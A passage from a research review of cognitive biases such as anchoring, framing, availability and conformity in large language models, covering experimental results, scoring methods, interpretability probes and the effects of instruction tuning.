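| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

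Irrelevant numbers had little effect on the strongest models, but comparison questions, such as whether a quantity is above or below a given number, still anchored about a third of their estimates. Irrelevant numbers also affect people less than comparison questions do.

The high figures for the smallest models are less certain. The test for irrelevant numbers ignores direction, so an estimate that moves away from 114 counts the same as one that moves towards it. The test also compares individual answers, so if a model's answers vary by 30% from one run to the next, a pair will differ by more than the 20% threshold even without an anchor. Only the significance test prevents this noise from counting as anchoring. The index also ignores direction, because the researchers dropped its minus signs before averaging. The two smallest models also gave many unusable answers to the two-step questions.

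*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) attributes identical numbers to a random generator in one prompt and to a reliable source in another, a comparison that neither of the experiments above makes. A model that treats anchors as evidence should shift its estimate much further toward the number when it comes from the reliable source. If the estimate shifts as far when the number is random, calling the effect a bias is justified.

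### Reading the probabilities

GPT-4 often gave the same answer 30 times, and sampling can't reveal small changes in the underlying probabilities when that happens. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) avoided sampling by using six small open models whose probabilities are accessible. The questions were variants of the wheel-of-fortune problem, about the percentage of United Nations countries that are Asian, South American, English-speaking, French-speaking or in the EU.

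For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the log-probability of all 101 answers from "0%" to "100%", rescaled the probabilities so that they summed to 1, and took their weighted average. This average serves as the model's estimate. On the South American question, Gemma 2B's estimate was 23.4 after an anchor of 10 and 52.1 after an anchor of 65. The shift of 28.7 points gives an index of 0.52. (The true figure is about 6%.)

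Each question appeared once with anchors of 10 and 65 and once with another pair, also 55 points apart. That makes ten shifts per model, and 58 of the 60 went in the direction of the anchors. The averages below come from the published shifts:

| Model | Smallest shift (points) | Largest shift (points) | Average shift (points) | Average divided by 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11.6 | 35.7 | 24.3 | 0.44 |
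| Llama 2 7B | −5.9 | 53.3 | 22.4 | 0.41 |
| Falcon RW 1B | 13.2 | 29.2 | 21.4 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 0.19 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 4.3 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 0.13 |
| Phi-2 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 5.6 | 0.10 |

Valencia-Clavijo compares a median of 7.17 points across the models with the 20 points found in people in 1974, but warns that the two figures are not directly equivalent. The median also does not show the split between the models. Three had average shifts slightly above 20 points, while the other three averaged between about 6 and 11. The average of all 60 shifts is about 15 points.

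The direction of the effect is well supported, but these are old models without instruction tuning, and several hardly seem to be estimating anything. GPT-Neo's estimates all lie between 39 and 62, close to the 50 it would give if it spread probability evenly over every answer. The test also had no version without an anchor.

Two different behaviours can also produce the same average. An index of 0.13 could come from a model whose whole distribution moves up by 7 points, or from one that copies the anchor 13% of the time and otherwise ignores it. Telling these cases apart requires the full set of probabilities, and finding where the shift arises inside the network requires other methods.

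### Testing thirty biases at once

Large test sets apply the same before-and-after comparison to many biases. Malberg and colleagues chose 30 that are often discussed in management research and wrote a control and a treatment template for each, identical except for the part meant to trigger the bias. GPT-4o then filled the gaps in the templates with details from 200 management scenarios. Five versions of each combination of bias and scenario made 30,000 tests, which the researchers ran on 20 models.

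In one anchoring test, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must allocate a budget to promote a new service. In the control prompt, the model chooses what level to allocate, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the treatment prompt, the model must first say whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model answers the two prompts in separate conversations and can reason freely before choosing.

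Most of the biases use this score, where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers and k is 1 or −1, depending on which direction counts as biased:

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Tests for other biases use a longer version that measures how far each answer is from a reference value. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no difference.

Dividing by the larger answer makes the score depend on where the answers fall on the scale, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a large change. A drop from 7 to 6 on a seven-point scale scores 0.14, while a drop from 2 to 1 scores 0.5. On the percentage scale, a drop from 10% to 0% gets the maximum score of 1, the same as a drop from 100% to 0%.

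### Which biases are reliable

Malberg and colleagues found that most of the 30 biases went in the same direction as in people, but some appeared much more consistently across models than others.

| Bias | Description | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bias | Wanting more information even when it cannot change the decision | 0.54 | 0.29 to 0.70 |
| Anchoring | Moving towards a number seen beforehand | 0.39 | −0.05 to 0.67 |
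| Halo effect | Letting one good quality influence judgements of others | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.53 |
| Hindsight bias | Seeing an outcome as more predictable once it is known | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.53 |
| Bandwagon effect | Following the majority | 0.33 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| Loss aversion | Weighing losses more than equal gains | 0.33 | 0.00 to 0.73 |

Information bias, the halo effect and hindsight bias appeared in every model, and anchoring appeared in all but WizardLM-2 7B. Attribute framing was similarly common, with an average of 0.41. The bandwagon effect had the same average as hindsight bias, but it was nearly absent in some models and very strong in others, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. In-group bias (favouring one's own group) was just as uneven, at 0.00 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B.

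On average, the models strongly reversed two human biases. People tend to leave things as they are (status quo bias), and to sell investments that have gained while keeping those that have lost (the disposition effect). The models leaned towards change in both tests.

Two other sets of tests also found that results depend on the bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers eight biases, 45 models and 2.8 million responses. On average, models gave the biased answer in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. In CogBias, Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 categories of bias in three models. Judgement biases moved answers by only 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, but in tests of response bias the models picked the first option on a list 77% to 79% of the time. The models' ranking also changed from one family of biases to another.

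*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic tests on the latest commercial models and no longer found the mistakes that earlier studies had reported. The newer models may reason better, or they may recognise famous puzzles and know the answers. Success on the original wording fits both explanations, and the models in Malberg and colleagues' battery date from 2024 or earlier, so it is still unknown whether current models would show the same 30 biases in unfamiliar scenarios.

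### English, Hebrew and Russian

Researchers have run most of these tests in English. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, compared 169 people with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in English, Hebrew and Russian. They tested the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) and confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief). They did not test anchoring or framing.

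Two tasks tested availability. One asked whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word, and the other asked whether R is more likely to be the first or the third letter of a word. The Hebrew and Russian versions used equivalent words and letters. The third task gave an airline's rule that passengers flying abroad must show a passport, and asked which of four passengers the agent needs to check. The right answer includes the passenger who could reveal a violation, whom people often overlook.

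| Task and language | People correct | GPT-4o correct | Claude correct | Gemini correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, English | 28% | 3% | 19% | 34% |
| Yes or no, Hebrew | 67% | 84% | 100% | 98% |
| Yes or no, Russian | 19% | 92% | 100% | 30% |
| Letter R, English | 24% | 59% | 72% | 95% |
| Letter R, Hebrew | 24% | 71% | 72% | 100% |
| Letter R, Russian | 36% | 94% | 43% | 70% |
| Passport rule, English | 19% | 84% | 93% | 100% |
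| Passport rule, Hebrew | 29% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| Passport rule, Russian | 49% | 45% | 100% | 100% |

The results don't carry over across languages. Claude got the English words wrong in four out of five runs and the Hebrew and Russian words right every time. But on the letter task, Russian was Claude's worst language and GPT-4o's best.

Grander and colleagues conclude that the expression of bias depends on language. The two word tasks are weak evidence for this because the facts they test differ between languages. "No" is more common than "yes" in the English and Hebrew collections of text they used, but less common in the Russian one. A model may also not know how often a letter comes third in a word, so a wrong answer needn't be the result of relying on examples that come easily to mind.

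The passport task is a better comparison because the facts and logic stay the same across languages. Claude and Gemini did well in all three languages, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about half in Russian.

Pantana, Castello and Torre (2024) compared English, Italian and Spanish in an earlier study, *Examining Cognitive Biases in ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 through Human Evaluation*, which tested framing among other biases. According to Grander and colleagues, GPT-3.5's performance in that study differed significantly between the languages. Neither comparison included anchoring, so the English results for anchoring may not hold in other languages.

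### Why a single bias score can mislead

A plain average of a model's scores across a battery of bias tests can hide strong biases, because scores with opposite signs cancel out. A model that scores 0.5 for anchoring and −0.5 for status quo bias would average zero, although wording or context strongly affected both decisions.

Ignoring the minus signs can also make random inconsistency look like bias. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline that picked its answers at random. As expected, its score was close to zero on each bias. But when they averaged the sizes of the scores and ignored direction, the baseline reached 0.54, while the 20 real models ranged from 0.32 to 0.41. The baseline scored highest because two random answers usually differ. Part of any real model's score could likewise be inconsistency with no particular direction.

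A model can also get a low bias score because it handles the test poorly. The smallest Llama model had a surprisingly low average bias, but it failed to choose an option in 33% of the tests.

Researchers can separate a bias from general instability by also testing changes that shouldn't matter. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compares rewordings known to affect people's survey answers with harmless typing errors. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the rewording meant to reveal a tendency to agree moved answers by 1.9 points, while typing errors moved them more, by 3.9 to 4.8 points in the other direction. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the same rewording had the opposite effect, at −11.9 points.

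The choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In Valencia-Clavijo's results, Llama 2 7B's answers shifted by 4.5 points on the South American question with anchors of 10 and 65, and by 40.7 points with anchors of 20 and 75. On the question about Asian countries, a similar change of anchors changed the shift from 25.2 points to −4.0. Differences between prompts given to the same model account for roughly 60% of the variance among all 60 shifts, and most of that variance comes from Llama 2. An experimenter who used only one of these questions could have ranked Llama 2 as either the most or the least anchored of the six models, depending on the question.

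In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) ran five experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judged how similar things were. They varied the order of the options, their labels, the framing of the question and whether the model had to justify its answer. All four affected the answers, and the preference for a position or a label depended on how the question was framed. Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not remove either preference. Averaging over different orders and labels can balance out these preferences, but a test battery with one fixed template for each bias would count them as part of the model's score.

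## Tests of what produces the effects

Different processes could produce the same framing gap or anchoring index. The five main explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the task.

| Explanation | How it would work | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A tendency learned from human text | Training text reflects how people choose and estimate, and the model reproduces the pattern | The effect appears in new scenarios, even if nothing suggests an experiment |
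| Recall of famous experiments | The text includes the disease problem and its usual answers | The effect shrinks when the content is unfamiliar |
| Acting out an experiment | The model gives the answers that the experiment is known for | The effect appears when the prompt names the experiment |
| General sensitivity to wording | Any change to a prompt can change the answer | Harmless rewordings matter just as much, and the shifts have no consistent direction |
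| A reasonable response to information | The wording or the anchor tells the model something relevant | The effect fades when the prompt supplies the missing facts |

More than one explanation may be true of the same model.

### Naming the experiment

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these explanations by varying two things at once. In half of the conditions, the prompt named the experiment, for example by telling the model it was taking part in a study on anchoring bias, and in the other half it presented the same task as routine work. The content also varied. It was either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure, such as a fictional logistics failure in place of the disease outbreak. Some prompts also gave the model a one-sentence persona, either agreeable or disagreeable.

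The framing test used one model, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model answered each wording about 160 times per condition. The table shows the framing gaps in percentage points.

| Content and prompt | No persona | Agreeable persona | Disagreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, unnamed | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Textbook, named | 62 | 56 | −32 |
| Invented, unnamed | 2 | 4 | −14 |
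| Invented, named | 79 | 54 | −46 |

When the prompt didn't name the experiment or give the model a persona, the model took the sure option almost every time under both wordings. When the prompt named the experiment, the model still took the sure gain in 99% of textbook runs, but it took the sure loss in only 37.5%.

Recall of the published percentages doesn't explain this well. The textbook problem should be the easiest to recall, yet it produced almost no gap when the name was left out, and a smaller gap than the invented problem when the name was included. Bose suggests that the model may have learned a general script, in which people avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses, and followed it when told which experiment it was in. The name may also have worked as a simple instruction.

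Giving the problem a wrong name would help separate these possibilities. If a prompt called the disease problem an anchoring study and the gap remained, the model would have to be recognising the task itself. If the gap disappeared, the model would probably be following the name. Bose has not yet run this test.

The larger gap on invented content is less certain. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, and with the agreeable persona the invented scenario had a slightly smaller gap than the textbook one.

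The near-zero gaps without a name could also hide some sensitivity to wording, because the model was already choosing the sure option almost every time. For example, in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), the model Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 runs of an edited framing problem. But loss wording still lowered the probability it returned for the gamble by about 11 points on average, the opposite of the human pattern.

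Bose's disagreeable persona provides a partial check. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the persona lowered gpt-oss-120B's choices of the sure option to around 50%, which left room for a shift in either direction. The gap was still only 4 points on the textbook problem, and it was −14 on the invented one. The check is weak because the persona sentence itself strongly affects choices. It reversed the gap whenever the prompt named the experiment.

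Bose used the same design for other effects. In the conformity test, modelled on Solomon Asch's experiments, five scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the model answered. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the experiment was unnamed, but did so in 83% of the textbook runs that named it. In its explanations, the model sometimes gave the correct answer and then overrode it to agree with the group. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the experiment was named.

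One of those Llama models, Llama 3.3 70B, did show the pattern expected from recall. When the prompt named the experiment and added the agreeable persona, the model conformed in 46% of runs with textbook content but only 4% of runs with invented content.

Naming the experiment had no effect on the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what has already been invested in it. The model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of this fallacy, so naming an effect in a prompt does not always make the model reproduce it. The task also included a statement that continuing had poor prospects, which may have been enough to determine the model's answer. In a fifth test, on favouritism between groups, the model refused to divide points in up to 24% of runs. The refusal rate varied so much between conditions that the remaining answers are hard to compare.

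### Known facts and invented quantities

Anchoring in gpt-oss-120B depended on the content of the question, and naming the experiment made little difference. On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was exactly 0 in every condition. On invented quantities, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model typically repeated the anchor as its estimate.

Bose acknowledges that this may be reasonable. The anchor is the only clue to an invented quantity, and a model that can recall a fact doesn't need a clue. People often shift their estimates part of the way towards an anchor even when they know something about the answer, but Bose did not test questions on which the model had partial knowledge.

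The comparison questions that Huang, Bie and colleagues used are closer to that middle ground, and anchors shifted the answers of even their strongest models on about a third of them. Bose's medians could also hide a result like this, because a model whose answers shifted on a third of the questions and stayed the same on the rest would have a median index of 0.

### Large gaps without a name

Chandramouli and Gernand did not name the experiment in their prompts, yet all six models they tested had large framing gaps when they saw only the scenario. Framing gaps therefore can't come only from models acting out a named experiment. The models may have recognised the disease problem without being given its name, since all four scenarios use its numbers. But Bose's textbook version was at least as recognisable, and gpt-oss-120B showed almost no gap on it until the prompt named the experiment.

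Differences between the models may explain more. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120B works through a problem before it answers, whereas Chandramouli and Gernand switched off Gemini's reasoning step and had every model answer directly. Reasoning models were also more consistent in Ge and colleagues' experiment, though the problems there could be solved with arithmetic.

The models also differed in their caution about losses. Llama 4 Maverick took the sure loss in only 5% of runs, while gpt-oss-120B almost always took it. The scenarios' exact wording probably mattered too, since the gaps changed a lot when Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased their scenarios. Running Bose's four conditions on the same six models, with several scenarios of each kind, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the prompts.

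### New stories and bare numbers

If models learn attitudes to risk from human text, they should show those attitudes in scenarios they have never seen. Payne (2025) wrote seven such scenarios for *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, one a French version of another. Each offered a safe, a moderate and a bold option with the same expected value. Five model configurations, including two with extended reasoning, answered each version 25 times.

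| Scenario | Choice counted | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | Boldest option | 1% | 86% |
| Border dispute | Moderate risk | 32% | 75% |
| Business merger | Safe option | 62% | 66% |
| Career change | Safe option | 42% | 87% |

The models took more risks in the loss versions of the game and the border dispute, but fewer in the loss version of the career change. All the scenarios had the same underlying odds and payoffs, so a fixed rule that treated gains and losses differently should have shifted the models' choices in the same direction in each one. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the problem in purely mathematical form, the effect disappeared. Payne concludes that the effect is embedded in the language of each scenario.

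These results show that context matters, but they do not isolate the effect of wording. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach who is losing has a good reason to gamble, and removing the story removes that reason. The reasoning models also became much more risk-seeking when the team was behind, so reasoning at length doesn't prevent large shifts when the situation changes.

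Some evidence favours a less human-like explanation. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) found in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* that models' errors on tests of this kind were highly inconsistent and mostly unlike human biases. Bose also describes a 2026 study by Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models. For most of the biases, how the prompt was written contributed more uncertainty than random variation in the answers did.

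General sensitivity to wording probably explains much of the variation between prompts, but it does not explain why all of Chandramouli and Gernand's models, and nearly all the anchoring comparisons in Valencia-Clavijo's experiment, shifted in the same direction as humans do.

### Evidence from inside the models

Huang, Bie and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that carry an anchor's influence. They used a method called activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The method has three steps:

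1. Run the model on the normal prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on a corrupted version of the prompt, which disrupts the answer.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but restore one saved value at one position and layer. If this brings back the original answer, the restored value carried information that the answer depended on.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer, but no more than ordinary words naming the subject of the question. The model's first reply, on whether the quantity was higher or lower than the anchor, hardly affected it. All the effects from the anchor-related words came before the middle layers. Huang, Bie and colleagues conclude that anchoring is "shallow" and happens mainly early in processing.

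This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Attention can copy information about the anchor to later positions. Restoring the value at the anchor's own position would then change little, even if later layers were still using the copied information. The result therefore suggests when the information leaves the anchor's position, but not when the model stops using it.

The researchers also traced only ten questions, all chosen because they had already shown anchoring. Without a comparison set, it is unclear whether the pattern is specific to anchoring or appears whenever a prompt contains a number.

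They also found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions that showed little anchoring. They suggest that other information dilutes the anchor as the model reasons. But a model may also mention an anchor less often because it can already answer the question correctly.

Valencia-Clavijo studied the prompt instead of the layers, dividing it into four parts: the opening scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. These parts can be present or absent in 16 combinations. The anchor's contribution to an answer, called its Banzhaf value, is the average change in the answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each of the eight combinations of the other parts:

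Banzhaf value = average of [log P(answer, with anchor) − log P(answer, without anchor)]

Valencia-Clavijo averaged this value over all 101 possible answers and compared the results for the high and low anchors. In Gemma 2B, a higher anchor raised both the estimate and the average contribution. In GPT-Neo, it usually raised the estimate but lowered the average contribution. Phi-2's estimates shifted the least on average, but it came second in a combined ranking because its contributions mostly went in the expected direction.

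The high and low prompts were identical apart from the anchor, so the anchor must have caused the whole difference in GPT-Neo's estimates, despite the mismatch between the two measures. The measures can conflict because they summarise different things. A high anchor might make every percentage less probable, especially the low ones. The estimate would then rise while the average contribution fell.

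Leaving out parts of the prompt also creates incomplete questions that a model would rarely be given in real use. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim to have found an internal mechanism.

Methods like these can show which words and layers affect a particular model's answer, but not, on their own, whether the model learned the response from human behaviour or whether the response is reasonable. A more informative test would trace a slot-machine number and a reliable forecast through the same model. If both influenced the answer through the same components and to the same extent, that would suggest the model does not distinguish noise from evidence.

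### When wording carries information

Some psychologists doubt that framing effects are always irrational, even in people. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each implies the other. They are information equivalent only if a listener can't infer anything relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

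For example, a speaker is more likely to quote the success rate of a generally impressive research team and the failure rate of a generally poor one, even if the two teams have identical records. So a listener who rates the first team higher may be making a sensible inference. Sher and McKenzie apply this argument to attribute framing. In their overview *Framing Effects*, they leave open whether it also applies to risky choices.

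Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*. Participants read that girls do as well as boys at maths, or that boys do as well as girls, and then said which group was naturally more skilled. Both sentences claim equality, but each implies that the second group sets the standard. In the first experiment, people who chose the group presented as the standard averaged 80% on a separate test of picking up implied meanings, compared with 70% for the others. The relationship held in the second experiment. For sentences of this kind, then, people who show the framing effect tend to be better at understanding language, though the same may not be true of gambles.

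In the disease problem, the argument is about what "200" means. People often use a number as a minimum, as in "you need 200 points to pass". *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment that used a similar problem and asked people how they had understood the number in the sure option. Of those asked, 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who read the number as a minimum.

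On that reading, saving at least 200 people is as good as the gamble's average result or better, while letting at least 400 die is as bad or worse. Someone who takes the sure option under the first wording and gambles under the second may therefore be choosing the better option both times. When the text gave both halves of the outcome, only 24% read the number as "at least", and the framing effect disappeared. However, people reported their interpretation after choosing, so some may have adjusted it to fit the choice.

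The strongest recent reply is DeKay's (2026) *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. Among 1,697 US adults, the standard wording produced a gap of about 24 percentage points between frames. When both options gave the full outcome, the gap fell to about 10 points. DeKay suggests that earlier studies may have missed the remaining effect because most had fewer than 100 participants for fully described options. Incomplete descriptions therefore seem to account for more than half, but not all, of the usual effect in people.

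DeKay's best-fitting model attributes the rest to how negative the words sound. It treats "400 people will not be saved" as less extreme than "no people will be saved". This is still a response to wording, but it doesn't depend on reading "400" as "at least 400".

### Applying these arguments to models

Chandramouli and Gernand's sure options also left half of the outcome unstated. If a model read "200 people are saved for certain" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", the sure option would look better for gains and the gamble would look better for losses. Even a slight tendency towards that reading could produce a gap of nearly 100 points if the model reliably picks whichever option looks slightly better.

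Researchers could test this by asking models how they read the number, adding "exactly", or giving both halves of each outcome. DeKay's result also changes the human baseline. With complete descriptions, a model with a gap of about 10 points would be close to people, and one with a gap near 0 would be more consistent than they are.

Models could also learn from training to make the inference that Sher and McKenzie describe. If people tend to write about good teams in terms of success and poor teams in terms of failure, a model trained to predict text is likely to learn the association. Its response to framing would then be both a tendency learned from human text and a reasonable use of information. But the inference is sound only if the person who chose the wording knew something relevant. When software inserts the same wording into every prompt, or an experimenter assigns it at random, the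 wording carries no information about the particular case.

### Why less bias may not mean better decisions

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, a commentary with no new data, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question whether developers should try to remove these effects. They argue that mental shortcuts often work well, and that a doctor may describe a treatment positively or negatively depending on the alternatives available. They also argue that an unbiased model would not be neutral. For example, correcting a bias against intervening requires a view about when intervening is right, and people disagree about that.

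This argument is strongest when the wording carries information or the decision depends on values. It is weaker when a question has a correct answer, because if a model gives conflicting answers to two equivalent versions, at least one of them must be wrong.

Consistency isn't enough to show that a model decides well. In Bose's unnamed runs without a persona, gpt-oss-120B had almost no framing gap because it nearly always took the sure option. A model that always took the sure option would have no gap, even if it turned down far better gambles.

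## Comparisons across model size and training

Commercial models differ in size, training text and tuning, so comparing an old model with a new one rarely shows which difference mattered. Researchers can isolate these differences better in open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Neither kind of comparison shows that framing and anchoring effects generally decline as models improve, since some effects shrink, some grow, and some depend on the task.

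### Larger and newer models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions from psychology to 12 models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They tested a leading model, a smaller model of the same generation and a predecessor from each family. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Each model answered each question about 100 times. The researchers classed every answer as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that most people give) or neither.

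On the six preference questions, the larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. On the ten belief questions, the larger and newer models were more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave rational answers to all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

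Across the four families, the leading models were about 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give a human-like answer about preferences, and about 41 points more likely to give a rational answer about beliefs. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same directions, although the 22-point increase in human-like preferences was not statistically significant.

Only two of the 16 questions directly concern framing and anchoring. The framing question comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. In one version, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure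 gain in the first version but gamble in the second. The anchoring question adapts one of the 1974 experiments.

| Leading model | Human-like answers, framing | Human-like answers, anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched their choice on the framing question every time and never anchored, while Llama 3 70B did the opposite. The switching is surprising because both versions of the question appeared in the same prompt, although the instructions said to treat them separately.

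These problems are famous, so recall could explain both results. A model trained on the psychology literature may repeat the choice people typically make when a question has no correct answer, and give the correct answer when there is one. Bini and colleagues also ran two tests whose answers are harder to memorise. In the first, models forecast randomly generated series of numbers. When forecasting one step ahead, the larger models correctly judged how strongly each value depended on the previous one, while the smaller models overestimated it, as people do. When forecasting five steps ahead, the larger models overestimated it too.

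The second test, which used charts of real share prices, gives weaker support for the result on preferences. The larger models' investments depended more on returns that stand out visually on a chart, which also sway human investors. In the GPT and Gemini families, however, the smaller models tended to invest less when those returns were good, and this tendency mostly disappeared in the larger models.

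The size labels are also rough, because most companies don't publish their models' sizes. For example, the "smaller" GPT model is GPT-4o, which came out after GPT-4 and scored higher on a standard test of knowledge. Bini and colleagues suggest that RLHF makes models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate, but they tested neither idea. All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, so they are now old.

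Later experiments don't show a simple effect of size on framing either. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4.1 had about the same framing gap when they had no information cards. GPT-4o-mini stood out only when the models could read cards. The clearest benefit of scale is in resisting irrelevant anchors, which affected the smallest models Huang, Bie and colleagues tested far more often than the strongest.

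### Before and after instruction tuning

The claim that tuning strengthens cognitive biases goes back to *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which compared pretrained models from three families with their tuned versions. One of its tests measured the certainty effect, people's extra preference for guaranteed outcomes. A model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second pair multiplies both chances by four, so under standard theory a person's preference should stay the same, but people often switch to the certain $3,000.

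The bias score is the share of answers that pick the certain option minus the share that pick its counterpart when neither option is certain. GPT-3 scored 0 before tuning. An instruction-tuned successor scored 0.24, and another that also had RLHF scored 0.67. Tuning also raised Mistral 7B's score from 0.03 to 0.29 and that of T5, an open Google model, from 0.09 to 0.17. Belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, also rose in all three families. Results were mixed for the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior third option changes the choice between the other two.

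None of these tests measures framing or anchoring. The tuned models wrote out their answers, whereas the pretrained models tended to respond with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to each possible answer. A model that barely follows the question will answer both versions similarly and score near 0. Some of the increase after tuning could therefore come from models starting to understand the task.

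### Swapping the tuning data

A comparison of one model before and after tuning can't show whether the tuning data created a bias or brought out something already there. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these possibilities with a method they call cross-tuning:

1. Take two open pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the data that each model's developers used for instruction tuning. OLMo's data, called Tulu-2, consists of conversations. T5's data, called Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks.
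2. Tune each model on its own data, and tune a fresh copy of it on the other model's data.
3. Repeat all four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. This shows how much the results vary by chance.
4. Score every tuned model on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' tests.
5. Treat the 32 scores as coordinates, and check whether a model lies closer to those with the same pretraining or to those with the same tuning data.

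If the tuning data creates the biases, OLMo and T5 should have similar bias scores after tuning on the same data. If the biases come from pretraining, each model should keep its own pattern whichever data it is tuned on.

The scores for attribute framing and anchoring follow the pretrained model:

| Pretrained model | Tuning data | Framing score, average (range over three seeds) | Anchoring score, average |
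|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 (its own) | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.66) | 0.04 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.58) | 0.08 |
| T5 | Flan (its own) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) | 0.15 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 0.18 |

Swapping the data changed the average framing score by at most 0.05, while the two pretrained models differed by more than 0.3. The anchoring scores are smaller and vary a lot between seeds, so they are weaker evidence.

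Over all 32 biases the pattern is the same but much fainter. The researchers measured it with the silhouette score, which compares a model's average distance to its own group (a) with its average distance to the other group (b):

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that models in the same group are no more alike than models in different groups. Grouping the models by pretraining gave an average of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Measured by distance, models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer together than models with different pretraining, while sharing tuning data made models only about 4% closer. Pretraining mattered more than tuning data in this experiment, but most of the difference between any two models comes from other factors.

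Itzhak and colleagues found the same ordering in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had tuned. This matters because Itzhak's team took shortcuts in its own tuning. It used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, and it cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

The tuning shortcuts may have affected the results. The original Flan-T5, which Google tuned in full, scored 0.44 for framing, while the researchers' version, tuned on the same kind of data, scored 0.11. More thorough tuning may therefore change a model's framing effect about as much as switching to a different pretrained model does. The comparison between pretrained models also combines several differences, since OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in the text they learned from.

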